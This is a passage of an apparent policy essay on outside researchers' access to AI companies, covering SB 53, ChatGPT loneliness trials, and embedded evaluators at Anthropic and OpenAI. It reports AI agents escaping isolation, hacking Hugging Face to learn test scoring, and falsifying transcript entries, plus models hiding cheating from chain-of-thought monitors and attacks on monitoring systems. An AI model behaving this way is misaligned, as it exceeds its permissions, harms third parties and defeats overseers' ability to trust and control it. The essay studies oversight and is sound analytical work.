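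The best reply is that the exemption for testing before release does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and other people's computers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that definition. The answer matters a great deal for the stronger models that companies test internally before release, but less for a product like ChatGPT, which is already on the market.

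### California and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to give evaluators access. Developers that give access do so voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI have with several groups.

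SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
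- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records and copied them, the developer would probably not have to report it unless someone was hurt. If a chatbot made a million users slightly more depressed, that would not count either, because the harm would not come from a single incident. Outside researchers do not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary.

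Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. Academics would benefit only if the government published what its evaluators found.

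### Objections to compulsory access

Privacy is a more serious objection for chatbots than it was for feeds. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they have not agreed to let a university read about them. Platforms made a similar argument against the DSA's rules, claiming that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. That reply shows the companies are inconsistent, but it doesn't address the risk to users.

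The procedure's safeguards are a better answer. Researchers who request personal data have to show a legal basis and assess the risks, and the regulator can confine them to a secure system. Many questions also need only counts. AlgorithmWatch, for example, could get its answer without reading anyone's searches. When researchers need the text of conversations, other people may not be able to check the work. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that some highly sensitive projects will need new forms of peer review.

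Companies also worry that access will reveal trade secrets. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns can change how researchers get the data, for instance by adding security requirements, but they don't automatically justify a refusal. This seems a fair compromise for most records. It is harder to apply to the details of a chatbot's safety filters, since anyone who learned exactly how they worked could use that knowledge to get around them.

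The last objection is that these laws give governments too much power. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee have called the DSA a threat to free speech, partly because the systemic risks it covers include effects on "civic discourse". Article 40 does not give anyone the power to remove posts, and researchers who obtain data can conclude that a platform is harmless or that the Commission is wrong. But a state authority decides who gets the data, and researchers' findings can be used in enforcement against the company.

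None of the seven conditions concerns an applicant's political views. The regulator must publish a summary of every request it sends to a company, but it doesn't have to do so for the applications it rejects, so outsiders would find it hard to spot a pattern of bias in the rejections. The risk of political abuse is greater when the evaluators work for the government, as they would under the SAFE AI draft, because a government could use what they learn to pressure a company in private. Letting independent researchers see the same evidence would make that harder.

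## OpenAI and MIT's experiment on ChatGPT use

Research on how ChatGPT affects its users has so far relied on OpenAI's cooperation or on the users themselves, though European law may eventually give outside researchers some of the company's records. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of emotional use of the chatbot, a four-week randomised trial and an automated analysis of more than three million conversations. Both found that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025) presented the link between heavy use and loneliness as a possible effect of the chatbot, but the trial did not test whether heavy use causes loneliness.

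### Nine versions of a daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers paid American adults $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used special accounts running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT with voice turned off. The other two spoke aloud. The "engaging" voice had hidden instructions to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions, while the "neutral" voice had hidden instructions to stay formal and distant. People in the voice groups could still type because the researchers couldn't prevent it.

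The researchers also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Three versions and three kinds of conversation made nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

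- loneliness, from 1 to 4;
- socialising, from 0 to 5, based on how many friends and relatives people had contact with or could rely on;
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, based on statements about needing it and being unable to cope without it;
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, which covers things like losing sleep or failing to cut down.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, answered surveys late or did not keep to their assigned version. These losses came after random assignment, so they could have biased the comparisons between groups.

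### What the random assignment showed

The table gives the differences in final scores, adjusted for people's earlier scores, age, sex and time spent with the chatbot. Asterisks mark results that Fang and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Random? | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.040* | 0.012 | −0.074* | −0.029* |
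| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.034* | 0.030 | −0.114* | −0.041* |
| Non-personal topics instead of open-ended | Yes | 0.022 | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Personal topics instead of open-ended | Yes | 0.032* | −0.012 | −0.058* | −0.030* |
| One SD more daily use | No | 0.034* | −0.054* | 0.106* | 0.040* |

Voice seems to have done slightly better than text, which surprised people who expected a more human-sounding chatbot to be riskier. But the differences are small. A 0.04-point difference in loneliness is about 0.05 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of 0.77 at the start.

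The evidence for the voice effects is also weaker than the asterisks marking statistical significance suggest. The regression table lists 981 observations, but its degrees of freedom fit 4,905 records, exactly five per person. If the analysis counted everyone five times, its standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, about 2.2. For the effect of the neutral voice on loneliness, the standard error would rise from 0.014 to about 0.031, giving a confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.02. Of the eight voice estimates, only the engaging voice's effects on dependence and problematic use would stay significant, and neither would after a simple correction for the 16 randomised comparisons. The links with daily use would all remain significant.

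Another of the paper's analyses gave a similar result. It used the repeated questionnaires, accounted for several answers coming from the same person, and found no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Because it averaged over the weeks, it could miss a difference that appeared only at the end.

Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot can bring back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed, because participants chose how long to use it after they knew their version. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people using text, so someone who types for six minutes may be keener on chatbots than someone who talks for six minutes. The time estimates are also rough, because the researchers inferred them from the gaps between messages, which can undercount the time people spend typing.

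Across all groups, loneliness and socialising each fell by about 0.02 points a week. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain these declines. Researchers can use the trial to compare one version of ChatGPT with another, but not to tell whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

### Why heavier users might be lonelier

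Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could choose how much more to use it. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, and that of 1,000 participants, 200 are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 2. Half of the lonely participants become heavy users, but only a tenth of the others do.

| | People scoring 3 | People scoring 2 | Average loneliness |
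|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 2.56 |
| Light users | 100 | 720 | 2.12 |

Heavy users are lonelier by more than 0.4 points, even though the chatbot has done nothing to anyone.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which would remove this gap if the 200 had been lonely from the beginning. But the same table would result if all 1,000 people began with a score of 2, and 200 of them went through a break-up or lost a job during the month, became lonely and then turned to ChatGPT. In that case, the adjustment would not reduce the gap. The association the study found is only 0.034 points for each standard deviation of daily use, so a much weaker pattern of this kind could account for it.

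Some evidence suggests that people did select themselves in this way. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Chatbot use may also cause loneliness. In MIT Media Lab's press report *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

The trial also included few very heavy users. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, and the most active averaged less than 28. Testing whether heavy use is harmful would mean randomly assigning the amount of use, for example by paying a random half of heavy users to cut down.

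### Labelling conversations that nobody reads

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied how people use the real service in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Their method lets researchers study private conversations without reading them. A language model receives a conversation and a question, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name, and answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of them detects such signs, the system runs the linked classifiers from a set of 20 more specific ones. The researchers keep only the labels, attached to an internal user number so that they can follow the same person over time.

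The researchers focused on heavy users of the voice feature, adding anyone who ranked among its top 1,000 users on a given day. Most of the roughly 6,000 such users who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But for a small number, more than half of their conversations showed some emotional signs. An outside team with a few hundred volunteers might not have found anyone like this.

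Classifier errors matter most when the thing they look for is rare. Take 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 really involve someone seeking emotional support. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag:

900 + 1,980 = 2,880 conversations

Fewer than a third of the flagged conversations are genuine cases, and the apparent rate is nearly three times the true rate of 1%. Analysing three million conversations instead would narrow the margin of error without correcting the overestimate. Classifier errors can also make differences between groups look smaller. If the true rate among heavy users were 5%, five times that of the first group, the same classifier would flag 6.4% of their conversations, only 2.2 times the share it flags in the first group.

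Long conversations cause the opposite problem. In the trial, the researchers classified each message separately and counted a conversation if any message triggered the classifier. With a false alarm rate of 1% per message, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in a 10-message conversation and 63% in a 100-message one. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how often a fixed-size sample of messages would contain a flagged one. The overall pattern remained, but the scores of the heaviest users fell relative to the rest. On the real service, they classified each conversation as a whole, so errors did not build up across messages in this way.

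The researchers checked the classifiers internally at OpenAI against a small set of examples. They also found that users who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey triggered several of the classifiers more often. This suggests that the labels are informative, but it doesn't give an error rate for each classifier.

Comparing the two studies shows that when people choose between voice and text, researchers can easily mistake a difference between users for an effect of the voice feature. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice as in text. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

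### OpenAI's part in the research

The same 11 people, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI, wrote both papers. OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and analysed the platform data, while MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions. MIT Media Lab credits its own team with conducting the trial, but Phang and colleagues say the two organisations worked closely together to design, run and analyse it. OpenAI removed personal information from the trial's conversations before MIT received them. The two organisations jointly wrote the announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

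This gave OpenAI a larger role than Meta formally had in the 2020 election studies, where the lead academics had the final say over the text. The ChatGPT studies' statement of contributions does not cover who had the final say. Still, the researchers registered the trial's main questions in advance, published an unwelcome link between heavy use and dependence, and acknowledged the lack of a comparison group as a weakness. They also released the classifiers' instructions. Outsiders can apply these to other conversations but cannot check the labels on the original three million.

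OpenAI has released several newer models since the trial, and some of the findings may depend on details that have changed. A classifier for replies that ignored a user's discomfort or need for space flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages and 3% of the text version's. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they finished a thought. If so, a later version that interrupts less could give different results.

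### Trials with a comparison group

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had no authors from OpenAI, supplied much of the missing comparison. It applied the paid deactivation design to 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. From May to July 2026, the study randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

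Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028, implying an interval of about −0.19 to −0.01). This group also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely.

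The trial provides better evidence than the earlier correlation did that ordinary use of ChatGPT can make people lonelier, but it is not conclusive. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, so it could easily miss or misjudge one of 0.10 SD. The last survey reached 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group. The researchers also changed their registered main analysis, though they report that a version closer to the original plan, weighted for dropout, gave similar estimates. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers.

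The trial compares normal use with almost none, so it doesn't show that heavy use is worse than light use. If heavy use were worse, heavier users might gain more from stopping, but they did not gain detectably more than lighter users. People who had held an account for longer did gain detectably more.

A chatbot built to improve well-being may worsen it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of one such chatbot at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster in the group with the chatbot. Without the comparison group, researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also uses a comparison group to study Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion. The researchers assigned some people to talk to Replika for 21 days and others to play daily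 word games. They also asked the Replika group not to share sensitive information, which may have made the conversations less intimate than usual.

None of these trials followed people for long enough to detect effects that take a year to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a year and links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being and less contact with people. But it surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI without assigning their use at random, so it cannot establish that the companionship caused either outcome. The link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT trial has the same limitation. The survey also lost most of its participants, with only 439 of the original 1,182 answering the second round.

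### Conversations that users donate

Users can give researchers the conversation text that they could not see when OpenAI analyzed it with classifiers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under EU data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, starting from each user's first day on ChatGPT. Collections like these show natural use over a long period and in countries that the MIT trial left out. Researchers could also label a sample by hand to measure how often a classifier is wrong, but they cannot tell from the conversations alone whether ChatGPT changed anyone.

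As with other donated data, people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users donated their chats, and the researchers had to correct statistically for who did. Donors may also choose which chats to share, as *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes about its companion transcripts. However, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that people who agreed to a further donation used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. But everyone in that comparison was an established user whose ChatGPT records the researchers already had, so the finding is weak evidence about people who would never share theirs.

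Privacy concerns may deter the people researchers most need to hear from, because someone who confides in ChatGPT every night has more to lose by donating their chats than someone who uses it for recipes. Software can replace names and places with neutral labels, but a long account of someone's illness or marriage may still identify them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates this risk using chats from the same four countries.

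Researchers can ask participants for records of how much they used ChatGPT without requiring them to share what they wrote, as Zhao and colleagues did with 326 people in their follow-up. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than those in the one-day group, but the records showed no significant difference between the groups.

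## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Donated conversations and paid trials can show how people use ChatGPT and how it affects them, but not how OpenAI trained the model or how its unreleased models behave inside the company. Outsiders need a company's cooperation to check its account of those things. In 2025, they mostly did this by reading documents the company supplied. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let embedded evaluators work on their premises, though on very different terms.

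### Reviewing a company's case from its documents

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much an outsider can learn from documents and questions. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its alignment tests, which check for goals and behaviour the developer did not intend.

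METR depended on Anthropic for information about the models' training, so it listed the assumptions behind its assessment and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that training had not directly shaped the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may keep cheating without writing about it, which would mislead anyone who monitors its reasoning.

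Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best evidence that the review was worth doing, because nobody without access could have found the mistake, and Anthropic seems to have missed it until METR asked.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers against what Anthropic's employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, since an employee who shares any mistaken belief the company holds will repeat it in good faith.

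Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but METR could not directly verify them.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but thought Anthropic was too confident in places. Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to act on unintended goals, without writing anything revealing in its chain of thought. METR considered this unlikely to cause serious harm, partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

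A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's later reports in a similar way. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

In 2026 METR began to do more of the testing itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.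 Exercises like these can reveal failures in the safeguards themselves, beyond the gaps in a company's argument that a document review can find.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness.

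OpenAI voluntarily invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach did not trigger California's reporting rules, which cover only a narrow set of incidents.

The investigators published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

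- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned about it;
- whether they tried to conceal it;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the nature of the test contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and two return visits brought the total to six days.

In that time, they established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. Their chains of thought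 show that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment.

About 95% of the agents involved in the breach were copies of an internal research model. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block its use for hacking. The investigators thought those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though testing this was outside their remit. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how the deployed version of GPT-5.6 Sol would behave.

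### How the extra visits improved the evidence

On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can make misbehaviour look almost universal. Suppose 1,000 agents can communicate and 400 of them join an attack. A search for traces of it might return 280 of the 400 and only five of the other 600, so 98% of the sample would be attackers when the true share is 40%.

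The investigators told OpenAI that their data were incomplete, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had chosen transcripts from agents that used the main message board, whether or not they joined the attack, so the investigators could calculate a meaningful participation rate. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

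OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board. The 90% figure does not cover those agents. It may also result partly from the board itself, where agents received requests and assignments from others.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (words or parts of words) each. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

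Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious attempts, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

### What the investigators could not answer

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training as far back as May and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of these topics, and OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

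The most important gaps concern the models' tendencies. In July 2026, before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate incidents like this one, including the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. Three of those questions were outside the scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | What the investigators had |
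|---|---|---|
| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | Logs from other dates and tasks, including ordinary work | Transcripts almost entirely from 7 to 13 July |
| Would the agents do something worse in other circumstances? | The model itself, to run many times under varied conditions | No ability to run the main model |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of what training rewarded | Neither |

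Logs show what agents did in the situations they happened to meet. To learn what they would do in others, researchers have to change one thing at a time and run the model again. They might give it a task that is possible, for example, or an explicit warning against outside systems. They also need many runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same instructions. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 independent runs is:

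1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Finding out when a tendency appeared takes even more work, because researchers must repeat the test on several saved versions of the model and collect enough cases from each to compare the rates. The Hugging Face attack would be especially hard to recreate because it grew out of several days of contact among hundreds of agents. Rerunning one agent alone could miss the effects of those interactions.

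OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution right after a break-in. But while the model stays deactivated, nobody can test whether it would do the same thing again, or something worse.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 of them, and they paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, apart from the redactions they describe in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but it gives them more assurance than a statement from OpenAI alone would.

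### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues, and compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can decide to end its supervision.

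Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This went beyond the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

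METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't judge the argument for themselves. This matters more than usual here because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, working through its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should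 see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

### OpenAI's agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its own terms.

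| Evaluator | Subject | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
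| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its assessment, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | Results for released models only |

METR's access to that reinforcement learning run, in which the model is trained by reward, gives it some of what the Hugging Face investigators lacked. METR can compare versions of the model from different stages of training, run its own experiments, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI chose which run it would study.

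The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December, with a fuller assessment to follow in 2027. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

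Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, the public report could have covered only about 5% of the agents involved. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see them, but the public will not.

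OpenAI can ask all four organisations to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports earlier principles in which the company asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model's tendencies, which outsiders may need to know about while the model is still in use.

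### The dispute over employee-like access

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow remits, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing."

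Apollo Research can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from a report built on one engineer's misunderstanding. It could also discourage an employee from raising a concern, since the company would learn who had spoken. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

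OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and the investigations valuable, but that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Both points seem right. OpenAI's assessors can test models and trace behaviour back to training, which gives them much more than a set of documents. But an evaluator who can examine only what the company has agreed to is less likely to find a problem that nobody expected.

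The first assessments also concern models in training and in use inside OpenAI. None of the four covers whether ChatGPT makes its users lonelier or how often it mishandles conversations about self-harm. Embedded evaluators might be well placed to study these questions, because the company holds the conversation logs, but someone would have to add the questions to the evaluators' remit.

### Dependence on the companies

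METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Both accept the computing resources they need for the work. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still need the company to invite them back.

In the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew a damaging report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. The observer of Meta's 2020 studies used the phrase "independence by permission" for this kind of arrangement.

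The conflict can also be commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so an alarming report about a leading model might hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet that standard and still have an interest in customers trusting AI.

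### Security and the shortage of evaluators

The companies have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also become targets, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several rival developers would be attractive to attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

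Working on site helps with this because evaluators can use the company's machines and leave the data there, but it does not settle what they may publish. Some redactions protect the public, such as removing instructions that would help a hacker. Others mainly protect the company by withholding evidence that would help a competitor. Redacting evidence about how to develop AI faster does both, as Anthropic's redactions in November did. An outsider who has seen the material is better placed than the company to judge whether a redaction is fair, so METR's right to comment on redactions is valuable.

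Few organisations can do this work. METR has assessments under way or agreed at both companies, and three people carried out the whole Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, and many people with that knowledge presumably work for the developers. If METR fell out with a company or made a serious mistake, few others could take its place or check its work.

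Money is becoming less of a constraint. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend much more, a combined $400 million or more a year if they spread it evenly. That money could pay to train many new evaluators, but it could also leave the field dominated by a company that partners with the developer it evaluates.

More evaluators would help most if they could repeat one another's tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team that doubted METR's findings at Anthropic would currently need the company's permission to see the same evidence. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger group of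 outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. The outside auditors can check each other's results on any model they can all use.

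## How much access an AI evaluator needs

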